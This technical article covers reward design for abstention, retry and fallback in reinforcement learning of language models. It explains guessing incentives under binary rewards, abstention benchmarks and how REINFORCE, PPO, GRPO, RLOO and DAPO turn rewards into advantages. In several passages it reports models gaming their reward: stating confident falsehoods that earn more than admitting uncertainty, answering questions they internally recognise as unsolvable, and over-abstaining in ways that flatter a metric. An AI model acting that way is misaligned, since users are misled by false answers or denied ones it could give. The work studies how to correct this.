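# Reward design for abstention and retry in reinforcement learning of language models

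## Answering, abstaining, retrying and falling back: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes and making high-scoring text more likely. Most such training scores only whether the final answer is correct. But a model can also say that it does not know, start its reasoning again, or hand the question to a tool, a human expert or a stronger model. Reward design for abstention and retry deals with how much reward each of these options should get, and how a training algorithm uses those rewards to produce a model that uses an option well, never, or far too often.

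A model that never declines to answer gives its false answers in the same tone as its true ones, so the user cannot tell them apart. Declining too readily is also a mistake, because it withholds answers that the model would have got right.

### How training with verifiable rewards works

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the product is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into something that follows instructions and solves problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) belongs to post-training. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, mathematics and code above all. One round goes like this:

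1. The training program draws a question from a dataset, for instance a competition problem with a known numerical answer.
2. The model writes several responses. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. Each complete response is a rollout. Sampling involves chance, so the rollouts differ.
3. A grader checks each rollout. Often it is a few lines of code that find the final answer in a marked box and compare it with the reference answer.
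4. The grader's verdict becomes a number, the reward. A binary reward has two values, one for a correct response and a lower one for everything else.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts with a better score than some baseline become more likely and the others less likely. The margin over the baseline is the rollout's advantage, whose formulas come in the next section.

Suppose three of eight rollouts end in the right number, and a correct answer earns 1 while anything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.375, so training makes the three correct rollouts more likely and the other five less likely. If one of those five is "I don't know", it becomes less likely along with the four wrong answers, because the grader gives them all 0.

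The procedure assigns rewards only to sampled responses, so a response that the model almost never produces is barely reinforced or discouraged, however high its reward would have been.

### The options besides answering

An abstention is a response that declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term broadly to include a plain "I don't know", a statement of uncertainty, and a reply that points out which part of the question has no answer. Training programs usually need a narrower form that code can detect, such as one fixed phrase in the answer box. Refusing a request on grounds of safety, policy or copyright is a separate subject, although some authors also call abstentions "refusals".

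A retry is a further attempt at the same problem. The model may choose to retry by dropping a line of reasoning and starting over, or the training procedure may trigger a retry after a failed attempt. A fallback action passes all or part of the question to a tool such as a search engine or calculator, to an expert, or to a stronger model. Unlike abstention, both retry and fallback can still lead to a correct answer. A reward based only on the final answer therefore gives nothing for abstaining, but does not penalize extra attempts or calls to a stronger model.

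There are three reasons to abstain, and they call for different rewards.

- **The model lacks the knowledge.** The question has an answer, but the model did not learn it. Birthdays of obscure people are the stock example.
- **The question has no answer.** It may rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. "Where are all aliens located?" is a test item of this sort.
- **The question omits needed information.** Kirichenko and colleagues give the case of a dog owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight.

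Whether a question has an answer, and whether it includes the information needed to find it, depend only on the question. A dataset builder can therefore label these properties in advance, and the grader can use the labels to reward abstention. Whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer depends on the model and can change during training. A small model may need to abstain on a question that a large model should answer, so a fixed label is not enough. The reward has to favor abstaining when the model's chance of being right is low.

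### Why a binary reward favours guessing

Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a 5% chance of being right, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

- Guess: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05
- Abstain: 0

Suppose a model's guess has a 5% chance of being right, and a correct answer earns 1 while everything else earns 0. Over a hundred such questions, guessing earns five points on average and produces 95 false answers, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing still has the higher expected reward if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else −1, since a guess is then worth −0.90 and an abstention −1. The difference equals the probability of being right multiplied by the gap between the two rewards, which is positive for any probability above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected reward than abstaining. A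 third reward value, given only for abstentions, can make abstaining the better choice.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalized the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They consider a grader that awards only 0 or 1 and always gives an abstention 0, and a test-taker who does not know which response earns the 1. Whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, abstaining is never the best response. Some response must be correct, so at least one has a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores 0. They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found binary grading in nine. The tenth, WildBench, could give an abstention partial credit.

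*Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about how the field scores finished models. Those scores affect training indirectly, because developers keep the data, methods and models that do well on the benchmarks. In RLVR the effect is direct, because the algorithm maximises the grader's score. In a talk with the same title, Vempala drew the connection to post-training, which he said makes matters worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

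The guessing incentive explains why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining. A base model has little basis for predicting facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, then by their theorem we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The peer-reviewed version, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds evidence of the incentive in practice. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The researchers also tested a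 remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy on all four models, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated how the grader would treat errors and abstentions, the models scored higher with the remedy than without it at every penalty tested. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three points or more, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

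The replies so far mostly qualify the argument. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) rightly points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model that cannot retrieve the fact and a reward that punishes abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. This matters because changing the reward can fix only the part of the problem that the reward caused. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the incentive account alongside a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues (2024), who proved that no language model can agree with the truth on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, answers that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know",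 while Kalai and colleagues do not count abstaining. In Kalai and colleagues' sense, a system would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would leave most questions unanswered.

### Measures

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a model that may abstain. For example, a model might take a test of 100 questions, 25 of which have no answer or lack needed information. It answers 70 questions, 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Twenty of its abstentions are on the 25 questions where it should abstain.

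| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered questions ÷ all questions | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | correct answers ÷ answered questions | 71% |
| Abstention recall | justified abstentions ÷ questions that call for abstention | 80% |
| Abstention precision | justified abstentions ÷ all abstentions | 67% |
| Correct minus wrong | (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions, × 100 | 30 |

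A model can maximize several of these metrics with a trivial strategy. It can reach perfect accuracy on answered questions by answering only the one it is surest of. A model that declines every question has perfect abstention recall but low abstention precision. Low precision indicates over-abstention, which readers can't detect when a study reports only recall.

Correct minus wrong summarizes the trade-off in one number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) made it the headline score of *AA-Omniscience*, their benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, which will not suit every use. They note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get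 right. Like recall, this rate can look good for a model that declines nearly every question. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably does this.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

If binary reward favours guessing, models should abstain less after RLVR than before it. Two studies from 2025 bear on this.

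Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and ran 20 models on them. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Reasoning models did worse, with abstention falling by 24% on average. This widely quoted figure averages only two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. Both learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning and did not go through RLVR themselves, so the figure concerns reasoning training in general.

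The evidence on RLVR itself comes from a smaller comparison in the same paper, between checkpoints of Tülu 3, a series of open models. The developers released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Abstention recall mostly rose while the model learned from example responses and then from human preferences, though it fell on questions with missing context. Recall dropped after the last stage, which was RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward signal caused the drop, but they did not test this by varying the signal.

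Their other results suggest that the models often detect the problem but answer anyway. The reasoning text contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one dataset of unanswerable mathematics and fell on another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Where that holds, the failure is more likely due to the incentive than to a lack of ability.

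Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know." in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer to a solvable problem earned 1, as did an abstention on an unsolvable one, and everything else earned 0. In the standard condition, the training set had no unsolvable problems, so abstaining always earned 0 and the reward was binary in the sense above.

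Every model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or less.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable variants. OpenAI's o3-mini produced these by rewriting ordinary problems, for example by deleting a key condition or making it ambiguous. The table gives post-training abstention rates on the unanswerable questions in UMWP and in SelfAware, a set of factual questions.

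| Model | UMWP, standard | UMWP, 10% mixed in | SelfAware, standard | SelfAware, 10% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

This is the closest thing here to a test of the incentive, because the starting models and the algorithm stayed the same while the opportunity to earn a reward by abstaining changed. But the added problems also gave the models practice in spotting a missing condition, so any change in their behavior could come from the incentive, improved skill, or both.

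The 10% mix had little effect on the smallest model, but at 30% its average abstention rate on the unanswerable sets jumped to about 90%. The sampling limit described earlier may explain this. A model that rarely writes "I don't know" is rarely rewarded for it, and more unsolvable problems give it more chances to earn that reward. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

With the 10% mix, accuracy on solvable mathematics problems mostly changed by no more than five percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On a set of 40 harder competition problems, accuracy fell by three to ten points. With a 50% mix, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but held steady for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

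Song and colleagues interpret the SelfAware results as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the results don't establish this. All five of their answerable test sets are mathematical, so we don't know how many answerable factual questions the same models would have declined. A 99% abstention rate on unanswerable factual questions could come from a model that judges its own knowledge well or from one that has stopped answering factual questions altogether.

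### How the strongest models of 2026 divide their answers

The models in both studies are now old. AA-Omniscience tests more recent models, but it covers only one of the three reasons to abstain, missing knowledge, because each of its questions has a single correct answer. The models work without tools and are told to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer.

The table's 2025 rows come from Jackson and colleagues, and the April 2026 row comes from Artificial Analysis' published standings. The last two rows come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision. The shares are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and score, and rounding can make a row add up to 99 or 101.

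| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, just under 5, and only three models scored above zero. A year later the top score is 54, even though the revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Much of the gain comes from knowledge and some from abstention, on which the leading models differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but when it does not get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three, despite the instruction.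 Gemini 4 Carbon does so about one time in nine, and it scores higher overall with fewer correct answers.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the revised standings, 4%, but is not in the top three by score. Given that rate, a score below third place means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, about half. The standings do not include how many of the declined questions it would have got right, so we cannot tell from them whether it showed good judgement or abstained too often.

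## How rewards become advantages

The most common reward for training a model to abstain gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training can make an abstention more or less likely even though its reward is 0, depending on the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question and on how the algorithm compares them.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method, and the later ones build on it. It aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over every possible response y. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and R(y) is the reward for y. Nobody can add up a sum over all possible texts, so the method estimates its slope from samples:

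1. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The slope of the expected reward is the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y).
2. By the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y).
3. The slope is therefore the sum of π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y), which is the average of R(y) × ∇log π(y) over responses sampled from the policy.

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y) makes the response y more likely. For each sampled response, the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

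An abstention with a reward of 0 contributes nothing to this update, but the probability of abstaining still changes, because probabilities add up to one and when wrong answers become less likely, something else must become more likely. Suppose a simplified policy has one adjustable score for each of three options, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The policy answers correctly with probability 1/8, answers wrongly with probability 3/8 and abstains with probability 4/8, so its expected reward is −0.25. The average change in an option's score is proportional to the option's probability times its reward minus the expected reward. For abstention that is 0.5 × (0 + 0.25) = 0.125, so its score rises even though every sampled abstention had a reward of 0.

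On average, an option becomes more likely if it earns more than the policy's expected reward. With raw rewards, this holds only when averaged over many samples. If we add 10 to every reward, for example, REINFORCE raises the probability of every response it samples, including wrong ones. Good responses gain relative to the others only because their probabilities are raised slightly more.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R(y) reduces this noise. The difference, R(y) − b, is the advantage. If b does not depend on the sampled response, the average update stays the same, because the average of b × ∇log π(y) is b times the slope of the total probability. That slope is zero, since the total probability is always one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives this argument for language models.

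The baseline that needs the least compute is a running average of all rewards earned so far in training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) uses it as a point of comparison. If the average is 0.3 and abstaining earns 0, every abstention gets an advantage of −0.3, whether the question was easy or hopeless. The updates are still correct on average, but the sign of a single abstention's advantage depends on how the whole run is going, not on the question.

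### PPO's learned baseline

PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the baseline for each question. A second network, the value function or critic, reads the question and the text written so far and estimates the reward still to come. Write V(sₜ) for its estimate just before token t, a token being a word or piece of a word. PPO builds its advantages out of the step-by-step surprises

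δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ discounts later rewards. The advantage of token t is

Aₜ = δₜ + γκδₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The decay factor κ lies between 0 and 1. Most papers write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the error penalty. If the only reward is a final reward R, and γ and κ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is R − V(sₜ).

For an abstention that earns 0, the advantage at token t is −V(sₜ). If the critic's estimate for a question starts at −0.25, the first tokens of an abstaining response get an advantage of +0.25. If the reasoning then goes wrong and the estimate drops to −0.8, the tokens of "I don't know" get +0.8. On a question where the estimate is +0.6, abstaining gets −0.6. With an accurate critic, the decision to abstain can therefore be reinforced at the point where abstaining became the better choice.

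PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely, it stops contributing to the gradient. *DAPO* (2025) points out that this limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.9 can rise almost to certainty, whereas one with probability 0.01 can only reach 0.012. A model that almost never abstains starts with similarly low probabilities for abstaining, so clipping can slow its learning to abstain even when the reward favors abstention.

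Training a critic takes extra memory, and Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once during PPO training. They also question whether the critic helps. In their experiments on human preference data, plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3 to 20% in win rate, and clipping was active less than 5% of the time. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, because such a model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations and its updates are less erratic than in the games and robotics tasks that PPO came from. Their rewards came from a learned model of human preferences rather than a checker, so the figures do not carry over directly to RLVR. PPO is still used, for example by Song and colleagues.

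### Baselines from a group of rollouts

If the model answers the same question several times, the other answers can supply the baseline, and no critic is necessary. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took over from Kool and colleagues (2019), compares each rollout with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. A rollout's own reward does not enter its own baseline, which keeps the average update correct.

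Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Dr. GRPO, the proposal of Liu and colleagues, leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, gives the RLOO advantage exactly. If G is fixed, this factor only rescales the learning rate. Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives some questions more weight than others. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group with one correct response in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, and a group with four has 0.5. GRPO therefore scales up advantages on the very hard question about one and a half times as much as on the medium one, and does the same for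 very easy questions.

DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage formula but raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, averages over tokens differently, penalizes overlong responses, and filters out some groups.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might contain one correct answer (reward +1), three wrong answers (−1 each) and four abstentions (0 each). The rewards add up to −2, so the mean is −0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1.5625 + 3 × 0.5625 + 4 × 0.0625 = 3.5, so the standard deviation is √(3.5/8) ≈ 0.66.

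| Method | Baseline | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | none | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| PPO, if the critic predicts −0.25 | critic's estimate | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| RLOO | mean of the other seven | +1.43 | −0.86 | +0.29 |
| GRPO and DAPO | group mean, then ÷ 0.66 | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

With any of these baselines, abstentions in this group get a positive advantage. GRPO would give each one an advantage of −0.38 under a binary reward, but a separate reward value for abstentions changes this to +0.38.

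The correct answer still gains more than the four abstentions combined. GRPO's advantages sum to +1.89 for the single correct answer, +1.51 for the abstentions and −3.40 for the three wrong answers.

### Which variants recent work uses

*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the most popular approach to RLVR, and its own method keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The main studies of ternary rewards also use GRPO. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same setup with groups of eight.

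DAPO is mostly used in modified form. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on an open multimodal model, describes a modified version, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) adopts DAPO without its filter. Other papers use mean baselines. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trains with RLOO, and Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, subtract the group mean and multiply by G/(G − 1). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, chose RLOO for their full-model experiments on abstention to rule out GRPO's normalization as the cause of the result.

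Recent work also differs on whether to use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. Standard GRPO includes one, but *DAPO*, Liu and colleagues, and Dao and colleagues leave it out. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty makes sense when the reward comes from a learned model that is accurate only near the starting model, but that a program checking answers has no such limit. Pan and colleagues keep the penalty, with a small weight of 0.001.

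### When abstaining gains

The sign in the worked group follows from a simple count. Write n(correct) and n(wrong) for the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts. As Pan and colleagues note, the group mean under rewards of +1, 0 and −1 is

(n(correct) − n(wrong)) ÷ G

An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's mean reward is negative. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, negative when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, and 0 when they tie. The number of abstentions affects the size of the advantage but not its sign. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the sign either, so the rule holds for RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. If a wrong answer earns −λ instead, the advantage of abstaining is positive when λ × n(wrong) is larger than n(correct).

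In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues give a different rule for groups that contain abstentions. They call a group "pro-abstention" if it has only wrong answers and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" if it also has at least one correct answer, meaning that training penalizes abstaining in that group. The rule is right about pro-abstention groups, which always have more wrong answers than correct ones, but it doesn't hold for every group it labels anti-abstention. The group in the worked example contains a correct answer, and its abstentions get an advantage of +0.38.

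Such groups are not rare on hard questions. Suppose that four of eight rollouts attempt an answer and each attempt has a 25% chance of being correct. At least one attempt succeeds in 68% of such groups. Among those, wrong answers outnumber correct ones in 62%, the two tie in 31%, and the reward discourages abstaining in only the remaining 7%. On a question like this, nearly all the groups that Wei and colleagues would count as anti-abstention give abstaining a positive or zero advantage.

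The training curves show the share of abstentions falling over time in the anti-abstention groups. Under the counting rule, we should expect this if most groups with a correct answer came from questions that the model gets right more often than not. The label "anti-abstention" does fit the binary reward, under which abstaining gets a negative advantage in every group with a correct answer.

The whole group shares one baseline, so changing the reward for abstentions changes every response's advantage. If abstaining in the worked example earned 0.5 instead of 0, the group's mean would rise to 0 and the correct answer's advantage under GRPO would fall from +1.89 to +1.26. Pan and colleagues call this a coupling problem, and they avoid it by adjusting the abstentions' advantages after normalization.

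### What GRPO cancels

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by a positive number a and then adds a constant c. The mean becomes a × mean(R) + c, and the standard deviation becomes a × std(R). GRPO's advantage is then

(a × Rᵢ + c − a × mean(R) − c) ÷ (a × std(R)) = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Both a and c have cancelled out. Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0, or as 20, 10 and 0. *DAPO* scores a wrong answer as −1 and Liu and colleagues score it as 0, but this doesn't change the advantages because each uses only two values. The only property of a three-valued reward that affects the advantages is where the abstention reward lies between the wrong and correct rewards, as a fraction of the distance from wrong to correct. For +1, 0 and −1, that fraction is one half.

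A mean baseline also cancels the added constant, but not the factor. Doubling all rewards doubles all advantages under RLOO or Dr. GRPO. If the KL penalty is outside the reward, a developer can scale up the rewards to strengthen them relative to the penalty. Under GRPO, scaling the rewards doesn't change the advantages, so the developer has to lower the weight of the KL penalty instead.

In a group with only two different rewards, GRPO cancels the size of the gap between them as well. Let p be the share of rollouts with the higher reward and d the gap. The higher-scoring rollouts lie (1 − p) × d above the mean, the others lie p × d below it, and the standard deviation is d × √(p(1 − p)). After the division, d is gone:

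- higher reward: +√((1 − p)/p)
- lower reward: −√(p/(1 − p))

Take a group with six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions. Here p is 0.25, and each abstention gets √3, about +1.73.

| Reward for abstaining | Gap to a wrong answer | GRPO | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | +1.73 | +0.075 |

A developer might set the reward for abstaining to −0.9 to make it only slightly better than a wrong answer. Under GRPO, abstentions in this group still get the same advantage as before. The choice changes advantages only in groups that contain all three kinds of response. In the earlier group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, it lowers the mean reward to −0.7 and the abstentions' advantage from +0.38 to −0.31.

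When one rollout attempts an answer and the other seven abstain, the attempt's advantage is +2.65 if the answer is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the error penalty. Che and colleagues show that this makes every error penalty effectively equal to one when answers are rare.

### Small costs become large

Developers often attach a small penalty to actions the model should use sparingly, such as starting again or calling a tool. They keep the penalty small so that being correct matters far more than avoiding it, but dividing by the standard deviation can undo this choice.

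Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct. Four earn a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0.9 because each includes a retry, which carries a penalty of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

| | Correct without retry | Correct after a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 |

In a group of four correct and four wrong answers, GRPO would also give the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. So on this question, it discourages a retry with a 0.1 penalty as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer on a question that the model gets right half the time. A penalty of 0.01 would have the same effect.

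How much GRPO enlarges the retry penalty depends on the other rewards in the group. If two of the eight rollouts are wrong and earn 0, and three of the six correct ones incur the 0.1 penalty for a retry, the standard deviation is 0.41. GRPO then gives an advantage of +0.70 to a correct answer without a retry, +0.45 to one with a retry and −1.72 to a wrong answer. The retry lowers the advantage by 0.24, compared with 2 in the all-correct group. The penalty is therefore strongest on questions that the model always solves, where a retry is least useful. But the same parameters govern retries on easy and hard questions, so strongly discouraging retries on easy questions can also discourage them where the model needs a second attempt. With a mean baseline, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the advantage by 0.1 relative to a rollout without the penalty, whatever the rest of the group earned.

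In practice the denominator also contains a small constant ε, so that the formula as Dao and colleagues write it is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ (std(R) + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero when all rewards in a group are identical. It also weakly limits how much normalization enlarges small reward differences. With ε at 0.0001, the four retries with a penalty of 0.1 still get an advantage of −0.998. The penalty would have to shrink to about 0.0001 before the advantage dropped noticeably, to −0.33. A developer could choose a much larger ε. At 0.1, the retries get −0.33, while the abstentions in the first worked group hardly change, from +0.38 to +0.33. As ε grows further, GRPO behaves more like a mean baseline with a smaller learning rate.

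### Groups in which all rewards are equal

If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the policy, whether it consists of eight correct answers, eight wrong answers or eight abstentions. This is true of GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions the one exception, a KL penalty, which still pulls the model toward its reference. PPO can still produce nonzero advantages because its baseline comes from the critic. If the critic predicts −0.1 and abstentions earn 0, each of eight abstentions gets an advantage of +0.1.

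A binary reward is the same for abstentions and wrong answers, so a group containing only these produces no update. In Wei and colleagues' example of one abstention and one wrong answer, both get an advantage of zero. If the abstention instead gets a reward of 0 and the wrong answer −1, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, respectively.

Groups whose answers all get the same reward waste computation, and they become more common as the model learns to solve more questions on every attempt. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which draws extra questions and discards the groups that would give no update until the batch is full. *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 42 to 50 when dynamic sampling was added. This was the last of several changes that together raised the score from 30 with plain GRPO to 50.

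The exact wording of the filter makes a difference once abstentions have their own reward. *DAPO* states the condition as a count: a group stays if it has at least one correct response and not all of its responses are correct. With a binary reward this amounts to keeping the groups whose rewards differ. *Yuan3.0 Flash* accordingly describes the filter as removing prompts with identical reward scores, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes it as ensuring distinct rewards. With a ternary reward or a cost for retries, the two versions no longer agree:

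| Group of eight | Filter on correct answers | Filter on equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | drops it | keeps it |
| 8 correct, 4 with a retry cost | drops it | keeps it |
| 8 abstentions | drops it | drops it |
| 1 correct, 3 wrong, 4 abstentions | keeps it | keeps it |

The count-based filter discards every group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups come from the hardest questions, and abstaining always earns a higher advantage than answering in them. A developer who adds a ternary reward to a DAPO program without changing the filter would therefore remove much of the signal that favors abstaining. The filter also usefully discards all-correct groups, in which GRPO enlarges penalties the most.

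Filtering out groups whose rollouts all receive equal rewards is more neutral. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the expected reward update per rollout unchanged, since those groups would have contributed nothing to it. The only difference is that filling each training step takes more rollouts.

### One advantage for the whole response

RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO calculate one advantage per response and apply it to every token in that response. If a model writes 900 tokens of reasoning and then "I don't know", an advantage of +0.38 makes both the reasoning and the abstention more likely, whether or not the reasoning was good.

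Text that good and bad responses share largely cancels out of the update. Suppose all eight rollouts begin with the same sentence. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if every token carries equal weight, the updates to that sentence also sum to zero. The remaining update acts on the text that distinguishes better responses from worse ones, including the point where some of them turn toward abstaining. But one group is a small sample, so accidental differences in wording also receive credit or blame until more groups average them out.

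GRPO averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. Liu and colleagues explain that this favors brevity among responses with a positive advantage, because the short ones get a larger update per token. It also lets wrong answers grow longer, because long responses with a negative advantage get a weaker penalty per token. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and by the standard deviation, wrong answers were substantially shorter than under GRPO. They found the same division by length in all five open PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

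They did not study abstentions, but the effect can be especially strong there because an abstention can be very short. GRPO divides by response length, so a token in a 50-token abstention gets twenty times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer with the same advantage. When abstaining has a positive advantage, GRPO therefore favors abstaining at once over abstaining after an attempt to solve the problem. When the advantage is negative, immediate abstentions get the stronger penalty per token. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Under either method, tokens with equal advantages get equal weight regardless of response length.

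Using a single advantage for the whole rollout is more of a problem when the model retries. A rollout that fails, starts again and ends with the correct answer earns the full reward. If its advantage is positive, training makes every token more likely, including those of the failed first attempt. Dao and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate advantage for each attempt.

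## The reward for abstaining and the threshold it sets

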